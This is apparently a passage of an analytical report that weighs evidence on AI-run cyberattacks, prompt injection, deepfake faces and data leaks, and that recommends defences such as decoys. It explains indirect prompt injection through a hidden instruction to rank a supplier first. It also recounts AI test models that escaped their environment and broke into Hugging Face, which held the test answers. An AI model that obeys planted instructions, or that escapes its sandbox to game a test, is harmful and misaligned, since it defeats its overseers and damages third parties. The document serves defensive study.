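Google's own wording is narrower than "end to end". In the passage that Otto quotes, Google says the attackers managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers an attack only up to the break-in. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords, installing webshells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely) and deleting rival attackers' webshells. Neither Otto nor Riley specifies whether the agents or a person ran these scripts. If a person did, AI carried out the break-in by itself but not the whole intrusion.

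The system also left a lot of evidence behind, because it was free to run anything it wrote. Google's analysts think this makes such tools easier to detect for now. It may also make them easier to count, because a defender who can recognise the traces can search old records for them.

### What "first" implies for the July cases

In September, Google's analysts wrote that they had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, according to Riley. All five cases in the July report were public by then.

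Google seems to have applied a strict standard for calling an attack fully autonomous. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another case from Google's September research, in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. If Google didn't count that attack as fully autonomous, it very likely wouldn't have counted the Mexican breach, where a person typed more than a thousand instructions, which is further evidence that AI did not work alone there.

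"First" means only the first that Google has identified, and its analysts did not publish an assessment of each of Check Point's cases. The database theft of May 2026, in which the human role is unknown, could also have been fully automated. Check Point publicly reported the ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign 11 days before Google's announcement, and no public evidence shows whether that campaign or the one Google identified began first.

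A first case also doesn't show how many others there are. Before the autumn, fully automated attacks were either rare or mostly undetected. They are less likely to have gone undetected if they are as noisy as Google found, though an attacker could have configured a quieter one.

### Signs of a rise since September

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all it had seen. Its judgement deserves a lot of weight because it has no product to sell and sees attacks on many kinds of organisation. But "a marked rise" doesn't show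 how common the attacks are, since it could mean a rise from ten to fifty or from a thousand to five thousand.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't separate them from the rest. It also counts reports rather than intrusions, so if criminals broke into one hosting company and 300 of its clients each notified the regulator, that one intrusion would account for more than a third of the 830.

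On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*). "AI-enabled" covers anything from a fully automated break-in to an email a chatbot translated, and a campaign can target a power company without breaking into its systems. The warning indicates that the FBI considers the threat serious, but it is poor evidence of how often AI runs the attack.

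Google's figures on zero-days are similarly limited because they don't separate flaws found with AI from those found without it. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with about 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have helped attackers find some of them. AI can also make attacks look more common than they are. Within days of the PHP fixes in October, hundreds of supposed exploits for the two flaws were circulating, and most were probably AI-generated and didn't work.

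John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", ITPro reports. He may be right, but his statement is weak evidence of how common AI-run attacks are. It would still be true if every criminal used a chatbot to write emails and none used an agent.

How common AI-run attacks are also depends on whether one counts attackers or attacks. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that these tools do what people would do, but faster and against more targets than a person could manage. Suppose one attacker in twenty uses an agent and attacks 500 companies a month, while each of the other nineteen works by hand and attacks 20. The one with an agent would make 500 of the 880 attacks, or 57 percent, so most of the attacks that companies see would be AI-run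 even though few attackers use AI. This may explain part of the disagreement between Marcus Hutchins, who called AI-automated attacks "extremely rare" in September, and the officials who described a surge two months later. The other part is timing, since ARTEX was only beginning to spread when he wrote.

The British agency dates the rise from September and the FBI dates the ARTEX operations from August, so neither is evidence that AI-run attacks were already common when Check Point's report came out in July. Check Point identified the trend early, but it described the attacks as routine months before there was good evidence that they were.

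### Attacks on Check Point's own servers

Arghire (2026), in *Check Point Security Management Servers Hacked in AI-Assisted Campaign*, reported on 24 November that an attacker had that month targeted the servers Check Point's customers use to manage their firewalls. The attacks came from 99 internet addresses and were aimed at organisations in several industries and countries.

SecurityWeek, which published the article, calls the campaign "AI-assisted". The 99 addresses and the range of targets don't show what AI did, since attackers have long used rented servers and ordinary scripts to reach victims in many countries at once. Without more direct evidence of an agent, such as saved prompts, the campaign should be counted as an attack involving AI but not as one that AI ran.

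### What Anthropic's misuse reports can measure

AI companies can see what an attacker asked the model to do, which victims and security companies usually can't. Anthropic used this information for its staff's analysis of attacks by stage and for its broader misuse report in September. AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations in the September report.

The September report covers far more attackers than Check Point's. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, lists 37 of Anthropic's group labels under that report. If each label stands for one operation, "most" means AI did more than assist in at least 19 operations, compared with two or three in the July report.

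Anthropic's November 2025 publication disclosed a single campaign, GTG-1002, while its September 2026 publication collected many, so the two don't show that AI-run operations rose from one to 19 or more in ten months. Anthropic also chose which operations to include, and it probably chose the more serious ones. The AI-run share could be much lower among all the accounts it banned for hacking, where someone who asked for help with one script counts as much as someone who attacked thirty companies.

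Anthropic could provide a better measure by publishing each quarter how many accounts it bans for hacking and how many of those were running agents against live networks. These figures would show a trend, though they would leave out attackers who escaped detection.

A count based on Anthropic's figures would also miss attackers who use other companies' models, and that group seems to be growing. Claude appeared in four of the five cases in the July report, but Chinese models dominated on the ten ARTEX systems that Check Point examined. DeepSeek's were the most common, and only three systems had American models set up. Gibson reports that the one operator whose work ran into a model's safeguards was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and soon switched to more permissive Chinese models. AI misuse could now appear to fall in Anthropic's figures because attackers had moved to models that Anthropic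 can't monitor.

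## The report's findings on AI as a target, forged identity and data leaks

About half of Check Point Research's July report covers attacks on AI systems, forged identities, and the sensitive data that employees send to outside AI services. These findings neither support nor weaken the claim that AI now runs intrusions. For example, pasting a contract into a chatbot may cause serious trouble, but it doesn't show who made the decisions in the Mexican breach. Check Point also misdescribes several of the figures.

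### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

An ordinary program usually keeps commands apart from data. If someone types "delete this file" into a spreadsheet cell, the spreadsheet only stores the words. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it reads as one continuous text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that many applications have no reliable way to preserve the boundaries between these parts. The model may therefore follow a sentence on the page as if its user had typed it. This is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content the model reads.

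Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI agent to compare five suppliers' websites. One supplier has added a line, in white letters on a white background, telling AI tools to rank it first. The manager can't see the line, but the model reads it along with the prices. A chatbot that follows the instruction gives bad advice, but an agent that can also place orders might spend the company's money.

### The rise in long malicious prompts

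Check Point's security products scan prompts to customers' AI systems for malicious text. Between March and May 2026, detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts observed, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point Research links the rise to indirect prompt injection because hidden instructions tend to arrive inside long content such as web pages, documents or the output of other tools.

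That is a reasonable inference, but length doesn't show where a prompt came from. A person can paste a long attack straight into a chatbot, and a company testing its own defences might send thousands of them. An update to Check Point's detection software could also have caused a jump.

It is also unclear what the 1 percent is a share of. The text describes it as a share of "everything observed", but the chart seems to show separate detection rates for short and long prompts. Companies were using more agents during these months, and agents' prompts often contain large blocks of outside text, so a share of all prompts could have risen simply because more prompts were long. If the figure is instead a share of long prompts, a larger proportion of them must have set off the detector.

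Check Point's wording varies by publication. Check Point Research wrote on its publication page that the pattern "suggests" indirect prompt injection is becoming "more operationally relevant". In its press release, Check Point called the rise consistent with a "routine attack path". The download page's headline, "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", presents the inference as a measurement.

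### Hidden instructions on 1.2 billion web addresses

The July report also cites a study by Khodayari and colleagues, who searched for hidden instructions directly. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 injections this way. Check Point Research wrongly says this scan found roughly 15,300, a figure that includes 3,312 from separate searches of two catalogues of internet-connected machines.

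The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. If most of Check Point's long detections came from ordinary web pages, its customers' AI systems would have to encounter such pages more than a thousand times as often as expected by chance. They may encounter injections that often, since agents also read emails and documents, which the scan didn't cover. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that every long detection was an indirect injection.

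The most common instructions the researchers found were meant to make AI tools produce garbage, and the most frequent wording was a request for random numbers. Thousands of others were notices to AI companies not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, or attempts to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job applicant. Only 13 were attempts to obtain secrets or a system's internal instructions. The site's own operator had apparently added the text in nearly four out of five cases, often as a defence against automated copying.

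The instructions also seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing the instructions. Smaller models followed them in up to 8 percent of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Even a low rate can be dangerous if an agent reads thousands of pages and has access to a bank account, but a model that adds random numbers to a summary does little harm.

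The study can't be used to confirm the rise that Check Point reported, because the archive dates from October 2025, five months before the rise began. It probably also undercounts, since a search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded differently. It does show that people were already planting such text on real websites. Check Point Research says that these attacks have gone from proof of concept to "routine use". That description fits website owners' efforts to confuse or influence AI tools much better than it fits theft. The report's evidence of theft and sabotage from real websites is much thinner, consisting of ten confirmed cases from another company's research.

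### Flaws in AI coding tools

Check Point's strongest original work in this chapter is on coding agents. When a programmer opens a project, these tools read its settings files and tend to trust their contents. Check Point Research found that an attacker could use such files in Claude Code to run commands on the programmer's machine. A second flaw let an attacker redirect the programmer's session and capture access keys, which could expose a whole team's shared workspace.

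Anthropic has fixed both flaws, but other popular coding tools also load project files automatically. A programmer who downloads a stranger's project to try it out might therefore let an attacker in without running any of its code. Such an attack wouldn't be an example of AI as an operator, because the agent only provides the way in and a person may do everything that follows.

The researchers also looked for secrets that programmers had published by accident. Claude Code keeps a file of the commands a programmer has approved, and some of those commands contain passwords or keys. Of roughly 46,500 published software packages, 428 included this file, and about one in 13 of those files held working credentials. That is around 33 packages, or fewer than one in a thousand, but a single working key can give a thief access to everything its owner can reach.

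Check Point found "security weaknesses" in 40 percent of 10,000 servers that connect agents to outside tools. This figure is hard to interpret because the report doesn't separate weaknesses that would let an attacker take over the server from minor faults in its settings.

### Who failed to recognise the fake faces

The identity chapter's best-known figure comes from a psychology experiment in which, according to Check Point Research, "trained super-recognizers" identified only 41 percent of AI-generated faces as fake and ordinary viewers identified 30 percent. In its press release, Check Point called the super-recognizers "highly trained reviewers".

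The link beside these figures leads to the wrong study, which James Dunn and colleagues published in the *British Journal of Psychology*. That study tested 36 super-recognisers, people exceptionally good at recognising faces, and 89 others, according to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, reports that they judged 200 faces, half of them real. The super-recognisers were right 57.3 percent of the time and the others 50.7 percent.

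The figures of 41 and 30 percent match a different experiment, reported by Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. The test used 80 photographs of real people and 80 generated faces. Participants saw one face at a time, for up to ten seconds, and judged whether it was "real" or "not real". Super-recognisers labelled 41 percent of the generated faces "not real", and two groups of people with no special ability labelled 31 and 30 percent that way.

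None of these participants had training in spotting fakes. The super-recognisers were unpaid volunteers, not professional reviewers, and were chosen for their high scores on tests of remembering and matching faces. A bank employee who checks customers' photographs every day might do better or worse.

Gray and colleagues gave other participants about five minutes of instruction and practice, after which super-recognisers caught 64 percent of the fakes and ordinary participants caught 51 percent. Check Point applied the word "trained" to the untrained group's score.

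The 41 percent figure alone is also weak evidence of how well people can tell real faces from fake ones, because someone who answered "not real" every time would catch every fake and wrongly reject every real person. Gray and colleagues corrected for this by also counting the real faces that people called fake. On the corrected measure, untrained super-recognisers did no better than chance, and untrained ordinary participants did worse than chance because they found the generated faces more convincing than the real ones. After training, super-recognisers did clearly better than chance, while ordinary participants only matched chance.

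Check Point's practical conclusion still holds after these corrections. A trained super-recogniser still missed more than a third of the fakes, so a company shouldn't accept a photograph as proof of identity just because an employee thinks it looks real. But the experiment used still pictures from one image generator, so it can't support the report's wider claim that voices, documents and live video are no longer proof of identity either.

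For its findings on forged identity, Check Point Research relies on criminal cases, such as the sale of AI voice agents that make fraudulent calls. The operator of a service called OnlyFake pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 AI-generated identity documents. Scam centres in South-East Asia hire people to appear on video calls using AI-generated faces. These cases show that criminals use and sell such fakes, but not how often banks or employers accept them.

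In one of the most elaborate cases, which Check Point investigated itself, fraudsters invited people into investment chat groups of roughly 90 members, nearly all of whom were AI-generated characters. The characters posed as experts and successful investors, and a companion app displayed made-up profits. The fraud relied mainly on the agreement of so many apparent investors to persuade victims, so it didn't need a convincing fake of any one person's face.

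### How much the high-risk prompts increased

Check Point calls a prompt "high-risk" if it sends sensitive company, personal or regulated data to an outside AI service. Check Point Research reports that such prompts rose from 2 to 4 percent of all prompts "in a year", and Check Point announced a doubling "year-on-year". But the data cover only October 2025 to May 2026, as Lee correctly reported in The Straits Times. A year-on-year comparison would need a figure for May 2025, which the report doesn't include.

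One prompt in 44 was high-risk in October 2025, according to Check Point's *Global Cyber Attacks Surge in October 2025 Amid Explosive Ransomware Growth* (2025). Mexico Business News' *Global Ransomware Incidents Increase 48% in May 2026* (2026) puts the figure for May 2026 at one in 25. The rate therefore rose by about three-quarters, from 2.3 to 4 percent. It slightly more than doubled from September 2025, when Check Point Research counted one in 54.

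Most of the increase came early. The rate reached one in 35 in November, according to *AI data leaks fuel surge in global cyber attacks* (Mitchell, 2025), and one in 30 in January, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It was 3.9 percent in June, which supports the July report's remark that the rate had stabilised. But *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (Gibson, 2026) reported that risky use was up again in October.

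AI use also rose, from an average of 56 prompts per user in December to 70 in May. With 4 percent of prompts rated high-risk, the average user sent nearly three of them in May.

Check Point Research adds that between 87 and 93 percent of organisations had at least one high-risk prompt each month. Such a high share is almost inevitable when organisations send so many prompts. If a company has 100 users who send 70 prompts each, and only one prompt in a thousand is high-risk, it would still have about seven high-risk prompts.

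### The sample and the classifier

The July report doesn't give the number of organisations, users or prompts behind these percentages. The figures can cover only customers whose AI use Check Point's products inspect, and companies that buy such products may be unusually worried about leaks or unusually careful. It is also unclear whether the same companies were in the sample throughout. If many law firms joined in the winter, the average could have risen without anyone changing their behaviour.

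The classifier, the software that decides which prompts are high-risk, is just as obscure. A prompt containing a client's tax return clearly belongs in the category, but one containing a job applicant's public profile is harder to classify, because anyone can already read that personal data. Check Point hasn't published the classifier's false alarm rate or said whether an employer-approved AI service counts as "outside".

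Small changes to such a classifier could greatly change the high-risk rate. Mexico Business News reports that 22 percent of prompts in May contained "potentially sensitive" information. If those were separate from the 4 percent rated high-risk, reclassifying one in ten of them as high-risk would raise the rate above 6 percent.

The June figures in Check Point's *A New Ransomware Leader Emerges as June 2026 Attack Volumes Climb Worldwide* (2026) are another reason for caution. The table shows them beside the July report's averages.

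| Share of prompts that were high-risk | January to May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **All prompts** | 3.45% | 3.9% |
| **Europe** | 3.95% | 3.9% |
| **Latin America** | 3.76% | 5.2% |
| **North America** | 3.33% | 3.6% |
| **Asia-Pacific** | 2.88% | 3.5% |
| **Business services** | 5.91% | 5.1% |
| **Telecommunications** | 4.06% | 5.1% |
| **Information technology** | 0.65% | 4.1% |

The rate for information technology companies was six times as high in June as in the previous five months. A change in the sample, the classifier or the way Check Point sorts companies into industries is a more likely explanation than employees becoming that much more careless within weeks. A similar change could explain part of the rise since October. Healthcare had the highest rate of any industry in June, at 5.7 percent, but isn't among the ten industries in the July report.

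The regional differences are small by comparison. Europe came first, though by June it was only average. Check Point Research finds Europe's lead notable given its strict data-protection laws, and concludes that regulation alone doesn't prevent risky use. That may be true, but the definition of a high-risk prompt includes regulated data, so the same prompt could count as high-risk in Germany and not in Texas if the classifier takes local law into account.

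### One prompt in 17, or one in 29

From January to May, an average of 3.45 percent of AI prompts across all industries, or about one in 29, carried a serious risk of exposing data. Business services had the highest rate in the July report, at one in 17, followed by wholesale and distribution at 5.47 percent. The rate for energy and utilities was 1.91 percent, or one in 52. In her article for tech.co, Mousicos wrote that one in 17 AI prompts carries this risk, but that rate is for business services alone.

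The mistake probably began with Check Point. Its download page has the headline "1 in 17 AI Prompts Carry Serious Data Exposure Risk", which doesn't mention an industry. The sentence below it gives the overall rate as 4 percent, or one in 25. Mousicos repeats both numbers without noticing that they conflict.

### What happens to the data

A high-risk prompt sends company data to an outside service, but that doesn't necessarily mean a stranger reads it. The harm depends on what the service stores, who can see it and how well the provider protects it. Check Point Research lists several providers that failed to protect the data they held. Chat & Ask AI, a consumer chatbot app, left some 300 million messages by over 25 million people exposed, and a customer-service chatbot for Sears Home Services left 3.7 million records exposed.

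Employees can also expose data without pasting anything. The report cites a demonstration in which ChatGPT, using an approved connection to Google Drive, retrieved more than 400 sensitive files in under a second in response to one ordinary question. The person asking already had permission to open those files but would probably never have found most of them. Someone who took over that employee's account could find them just as quickly.

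## What defenders should do

Check Point groups its advice under three headings and links products to each. Security for AI means protecting the AI systems a company depends on. Security by AI means using AI to stop attacks as fast as they happen. Security with AI means governing how employees use AI.

| Heading | General measures | Check Point products |
|---|---|---|
| **Security for AI** | List the AI systems that outsiders can reach, limit what agents may do, test them before release and after every change | AI Agent Security, AI Red Teaming, WAF, AI Factory Security, Exposure Management |
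| **Security by AI** | Detect and block attacks without waiting for a person | ThreatCloud AI, Frontier AI Models Readiness Program |
| **Security with AI** | Find out which AI tools employees use, stop sensitive data before it leaves, look for stolen passwords | Workforce AI Security, Exposure Management |

A company can do much of the first row without buying anything from Check Point, and recent attacks give it good reason to. The database theft of May 2026 began on a data-analysis notebook that was open to the internet. In another case, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, an AI agent got in through Langflow, the tool for building AI applications, and went on to encrypt and wipe a company's production database (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

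The defense recommended in the second row is almost the same as the product Check Point sells. Check Point Research writes that protection against AI-powered attacks "requires a frontier AI model-powered threat prevention engine", but gives no figures for how many attacks its own engine stops or how often that engine blocks legitimate work.

The case for governing staff use of AI tools, the third row, is weak if the aim is to prevent intrusions. Check Point Research claims that every targeted attack in the report was more precise because of information the attacker already had, and that much of this information had leaked through employees' AI tools. But none of the published investigations of the five intrusions traces the break-in to something an employee typed into a chatbot. Governing staff use is still worthwhile because it protects confidential data.

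Fred Streefland's advice to security chiefs is more general. He tells them to re-test their existing controls against AI-powered attacks, review how they handle software flaws, find out what AI their organisation runs, and stop assuming people are who they claim to be. He promises that they can succeed with the report's insights and "the suggested Check Point products". Yet he also writes that "the basics still stayed the same" and that a risk assessment remains the foundation of a security strategy, and most of Check Point's critics would agree with him on both points.

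### The case for ordinary security practice

The rival advice is to patch promptly, protect logins, separate networks and monitor them, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. The cases support this advice well. The FortiGate attacker needed only weak passwords and login pages without multi-factor authentication. The attacker in Mexico used publicly known flaws, and better defences stopped Claude at the Monterrey water utility. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-agent attacks it had seen.

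The best test of this view came in the same week as Check Point's report, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. The company had relaxed the safeguards of two models to measure how well they could hack. The models escaped the test environment through a zero-day vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, which held the answers to the test.

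In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, written for Sophos, McKerchar accepts that this proves AI can carry out an intrusion from end to end, but argues that it matters "surprisingly little" whether the attacker is a person or an AI. The agent exploited flaws, stole passwords and reused them to move around, as human intruders do. He therefore recommends blocking the techniques that exploits rely on, treating logins as a main line of defence, and exposing fewer systems to the internet.

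His point about techniques applies even to zero-days, which nobody can patch. Security software can, for example, block a web server from starting a command prompt without knowing which flaw the attacker exploited, so the same rule works against old flaws and ones an agent has just found.

How much defenders need agents depends on how much time is left once prevention has failed. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* instead ties that need to how much attackers use them. Drawing on GTG-1002, it argues that if attackers use agents for 90 percent of an attack, security teams must use agents for 90 percent of their own sorting of alarms, investigation and repair. But the first percentage doesn't determine the second. An update installed last week needs no AI to stop an agent, and a stolen key that someone disabled yesterday is as useless to an agent as to a person.

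Defenders can have very little time to respond, with or without AI. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders sometimes hand over access to other attackers in under 30 seconds, so an alarm that staff would normally leave for later can quickly become a serious compromise. Yet many organisations are too slow to catch even a patient human intruder. In the same report, the median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long espionage operations and North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers.

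The weakness of the rival advice is that organisations still don't follow it after decades, as their slow patching shows. A company with 3,000 machines will always have one that somebody forgot, and an AI agent can try all 3,000. So the company also needs a plan for after an attacker gets in.

### The database theft against a four-hour review

Clark's published timeline shows which measures would have been fast enough. Suppose the same attack hit a company whose security team reviews alerts every four hours, at 18:00 and 22:00.

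The attacker connects to the notebook at 18:23 and starts searching it for passwords and keys within 30 seconds. The attacker uses the first stolen cloud key at 19:26, and the database is gone by 19:32. The team sees the alerts at 22:00, about two and a half hours after losing the database.

| Measure | When it takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Update the notebook software or close it to the internet** | Before the attack | The attacker can't use this way in |
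| **Keep powerful cloud keys off the notebook** | Before the attack | The attacker gets one machine |
| **Require a second check at the gateway server** | 19:30 | The stolen login key isn't enough |
| **Suspend a cloud key automatically when it's used from an unfamiliar address** | 19:26 | Works if it takes less than 21 seconds |
| **Replace the gateway's login key automatically** | 19:27 | Works if it takes less than about three and a half minutes |
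| **Call a member of staff at any hour** | From 18:24 | In time only because the attacker paused |
| **Review alerts every four hours** | 22:00 | Too late to save the data |

The first three measures work without anyone having to react to an attack. Separating the network isn't one of them, because the gateway was the controlled route to the internal machines and the agent had valid credentials. A separated network therefore also needs strong authentication at its gateway.

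The 21 seconds are the time between the first use of the stolen cloud key and the first request for the gateway's login key. Once the agent has the login key, suspending the cloud key no longer helps, and the company has to replace the login key before the agent uses it at 19:30. No person could suspend the cloud key within 21 seconds, and few could replace the login key by 19:30. A company whose cloud logs arrive five minutes late would be too late to do either, however good its detection rules were.

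An automatic block should also suspend the key, which stops requests from any internet address. The attacker sent 12 requests for secrets in 22 seconds from 11 addresses, so a rule that blocked each suspicious address would have blocked ones the attacker had already stopped using.

Human staff had a better chance than usual of intervening in time because the attacker paused for 48 minutes. The keys went unused for 62 minutes after the search began, so someone alerted at 18:30 could have changed them all before the attacker used them at 19:26. If staff ran a review every four hours, the chance that one happened to fall in that gap would have been about one in four. Without the pause, the gap would have been 14 minutes and the chance about one in 17.

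A late review can't get the stolen data back, but it can still show what the attacker took and which passwords to change, and it may prevent a second intrusion.

### Whether defenders notice an agent

Victims' own defences exposed the AI in few of the July report's cases, but Hugging Face's defences did catch a break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts its security alarms to separate real signals from daily noise, and connecting several of those signals revealed the break-in. AI agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

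This is good field evidence that AI helps defenders, but the help came after the agent had already moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a member of staff "in minutes, any day of the week".

McKerchar draws a different conclusion from the same attack. He calls it "loud" and says existing detections caught it. Elastic, another security vendor, matches each stage to rules already in its products. Both are probably right that the actions were recognisable, but a list of matching rules drawn up afterwards doesn't show that an ordinary company would have picked those alarms out of thousands or acted on them before Monday.

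Most of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), and every failed login or refused connection can leave a trace. The agent averaged about three actions a minute over the roughly four days of the attack. Google's analysts found that exploit_agent was also noisy, and Otto reports that it traded stealth for speed. But more traces also mean more evidence for defenders to interpret, as Hugging Face notes.

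McKerchar thinks agents will find it hard to become stealthy, because there is no large body of published writing on stealth for models to learn from and training on programming tasks doesn't reward going unnoticed. But he also reports that Sophos found an attacker using a dozen AI agents to test ways past security software, and that within days the agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. An agent that can try each technique against the real product and keep what works doesn't need to learn stealth from published writing. Stealthy attacks are also the least likely to appear in anyone's evidence.

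Clark suggests looking for what an intruder is trying to achieve, such as reading passwords or copying a database, because an agent writes different commands for every target. This advice should stay useful longer than a list of known commands or addresses.

### Automatic responses and decoys

Two studies from November 2026 tested automatic defences against AI agents. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small web service that leaked its access key on a forgotten page, then told a small open model where to look. With the leak in place, the model stole the records in all 20 attempts. It failed in all 20 when Ghifiardi closed the page, and in all 20 when he put a decoy key on the page. In 19 of the decoy attempts, the model tried the decoy key and the system cut it off.

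So the decoy added no protection beyond closing the leak, but it did identify the attacker, which a closed page can't do. In a separate test on a cloud server, a client that logged in to a fake service was cut off within about 0.3 seconds, while another client completed all 100 of its legitimate requests.

Decoy placement matters. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left decoys beside the real leak, and the agent bypassed them and reached the real key in six requests. A company that hides a fake key among five genuine ones may therefore learn nothing from it. It should remove the genuine keys and leave the fake one in their place.

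In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested decoys on web applications with unfixed flaws. Before each attack, AI agents read the application's code and designed fake pages and passwords for it. Once a visitor used a decoy or sent an attack to a likely weak point, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with nothing valuable in it.

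| Attacker and test | Real application compromised, no defence | With decoys and rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks** | 26 | 5 |
| **ARTEX, same 40 tasks** | 20 | 0 |
| **ARTEX, 20 new tasks** | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 defended ARTEX runs in the second row were invalid or never took place, so the zero is based on 31 runs. The router typically identified ARTEX after about six requests and 27 seconds. In 26 of the 60 ARTEX tasks, the exploit worked, but on the copy. That makes the method attractive for flaws nobody has found or fixed yet, since defenders can't use Ghifiardi's simpler remedy of closing the hole.

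These results also bear on Check Point's claim that defence at machine speed requires a frontier model. Ghifiardi's cut-off was a fixed rule, and a simple rule is faster than a language model. In Roh and colleagues' set-up in the table, AI planned the decoys in advance, for about $2 an application, but ordinary code made every decision during the attack. They also tested a version with extra rules and a model that invented new decoys during the attack, at nearly $2 a run. Opus 4.8 got through that version once instead of five times, a difference too small to rule out chance.

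The harm from false alarms is harder to judge. A harmless program that followed links in 117 runs was never sent to the copy. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent, which would put up to 300 customers a day in a fake shop on a site with 10,000 daily visitors. The router never sends anyone back. Ghifiardi saw one false alarm, when a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key picked up the decoy key instead and lost its access. As companies run more agents on their own systems, it becomes less true that only an intruder would touch a decoy. His 15-minute cut-off is a sensible compromise because an agent blocked by mistake loses access for only that long.

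These lab setups differ from a real company in bigger ways. Ghifiardi used small models and one target. Roh and colleagues gave the attacker its own connection, so the router could always identify it. The database thief's changing addresses would have looked like a series of new visitors. Roh and colleagues also didn't compare rerouting the attacker with blocking it. *SoK* (Bridges, 2025), an older review of decoy systems run by language models, found only incremental progress in real deployments.

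### What AI providers can do

The company that supplies the model can see the attacker's requests and can see one account working on 30 organisations, while each victim sees only its own break-in. The company can warn all 30, close the account, and share indicators of compromise with other defenders. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic warned the organisations, closed the account, and shared indicators privately.

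Monitoring by AI providers is a useful extra layer, but nobody should rely on it. The attacker in Mexico used Claude for about seven weeks. OpenAI was slow to recognise an attack by its own models. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July about the disclosed attack, but realised only on 20 July, 11 days after the attack began, that its own test was responsible. Hugging Face had already disabled the stolen credentials by then. Those were internal test models, so the delay is stronger evidence about how OpenAI controls its research than about how it monitors customers.

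Open models further limit what providers can do, because an attacker who runs one on a private machine has no account to close. A ban might only cause a system such as exploit_agent to switch to an open model. If the attacker rents an open model from a hosting company, that company could in principle monitor its use, but it would have to be willing to.

Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face gave the attack log to commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work, because a request to analyse hundreds of malicious commands looks much like an attacker's request. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident. Providers could block fewer legitimate requests by approving incident responders in advance.

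### Priorities for a small organisation

A firm with 30 employees and no security staff can't watch alarms, so it should start with measures that work while everyone is asleep.

1. **Install updates automatically and take unnecessary services off the internet.** Known flaws opened the way in Mexico and in the database theft.
2. **Require a second check on every remote login.** This would have defeated the method behind more than 600 FortiGate break-ins.
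3. **Keep a backup that nobody can delete from the office network.** The JadePuffer agent wiped a database, and the FortiGate attacker went looking for backup servers. A second copy offline also covers a breach of the backup company, such as the one at ConnectWise.
4. **Remove passwords and keys from machines that face the internet.** Bissa Scanner collected them in bulk, and the database thief needed only two.
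5. **Pay an outside firm to watch for alarms, with permission to disconnect a machine or an account at night.** Without that permission the firm can only leave a message, and Hugging Face's weekend shows how far an agent can get before Monday.

Defenders can start with just a short list of the AI services that employees are allowed to use, which costs nothing. They can add decoys and special AI defences later.

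### Priorities for a large organisation

A bank or a ministry needs the same protections, but its difficulty is applying them to thousands of machines that different teams own.

1. **Find every system that outsiders can reach, including notebooks and AI tools, and fix those first.** Closing the hole did all the preventive work in Ghifiardi's experiment.
2. **Limit what each key can open.** In the database theft, a key from a notebook led to the login for the internal network.
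3. **Suspend suspicious keys and accounts automatically.** The database thief left 21 seconds for this. The organisation should begin where a mistaken block does little harm, and make every block short and easy to undo.
4. **Have someone on call who can act within minutes on any day.** Hugging Face made this change after detecting its intruder late.
5. **Put decoy keys where real ones used to be.** They cost little and caught the agent in 19 of 20 trials, but staff should check whether one of the organisation's own agents took the bait.
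6. **Use AI to sort alarms, and keep a tested model in-house for investigations.** Hugging Face's experience supports both, though it is a single case at a company that knows AI unusually well.
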